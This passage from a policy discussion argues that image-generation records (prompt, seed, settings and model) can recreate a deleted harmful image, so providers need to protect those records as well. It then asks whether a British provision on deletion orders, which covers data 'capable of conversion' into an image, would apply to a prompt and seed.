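The record also needs protection. With a deterministic sampler, anyone with the prompt, seed, settings and model can recreate an image after its file is deleted, so a provider that deletes a harmful image but leaves its full record open to all staff has not really removed it. The British provision on deletion orders covers stored data that is "capable of conversion" into an image. It is unclear whether a prompt and a seed would count, since they cannot produce the image without the model.
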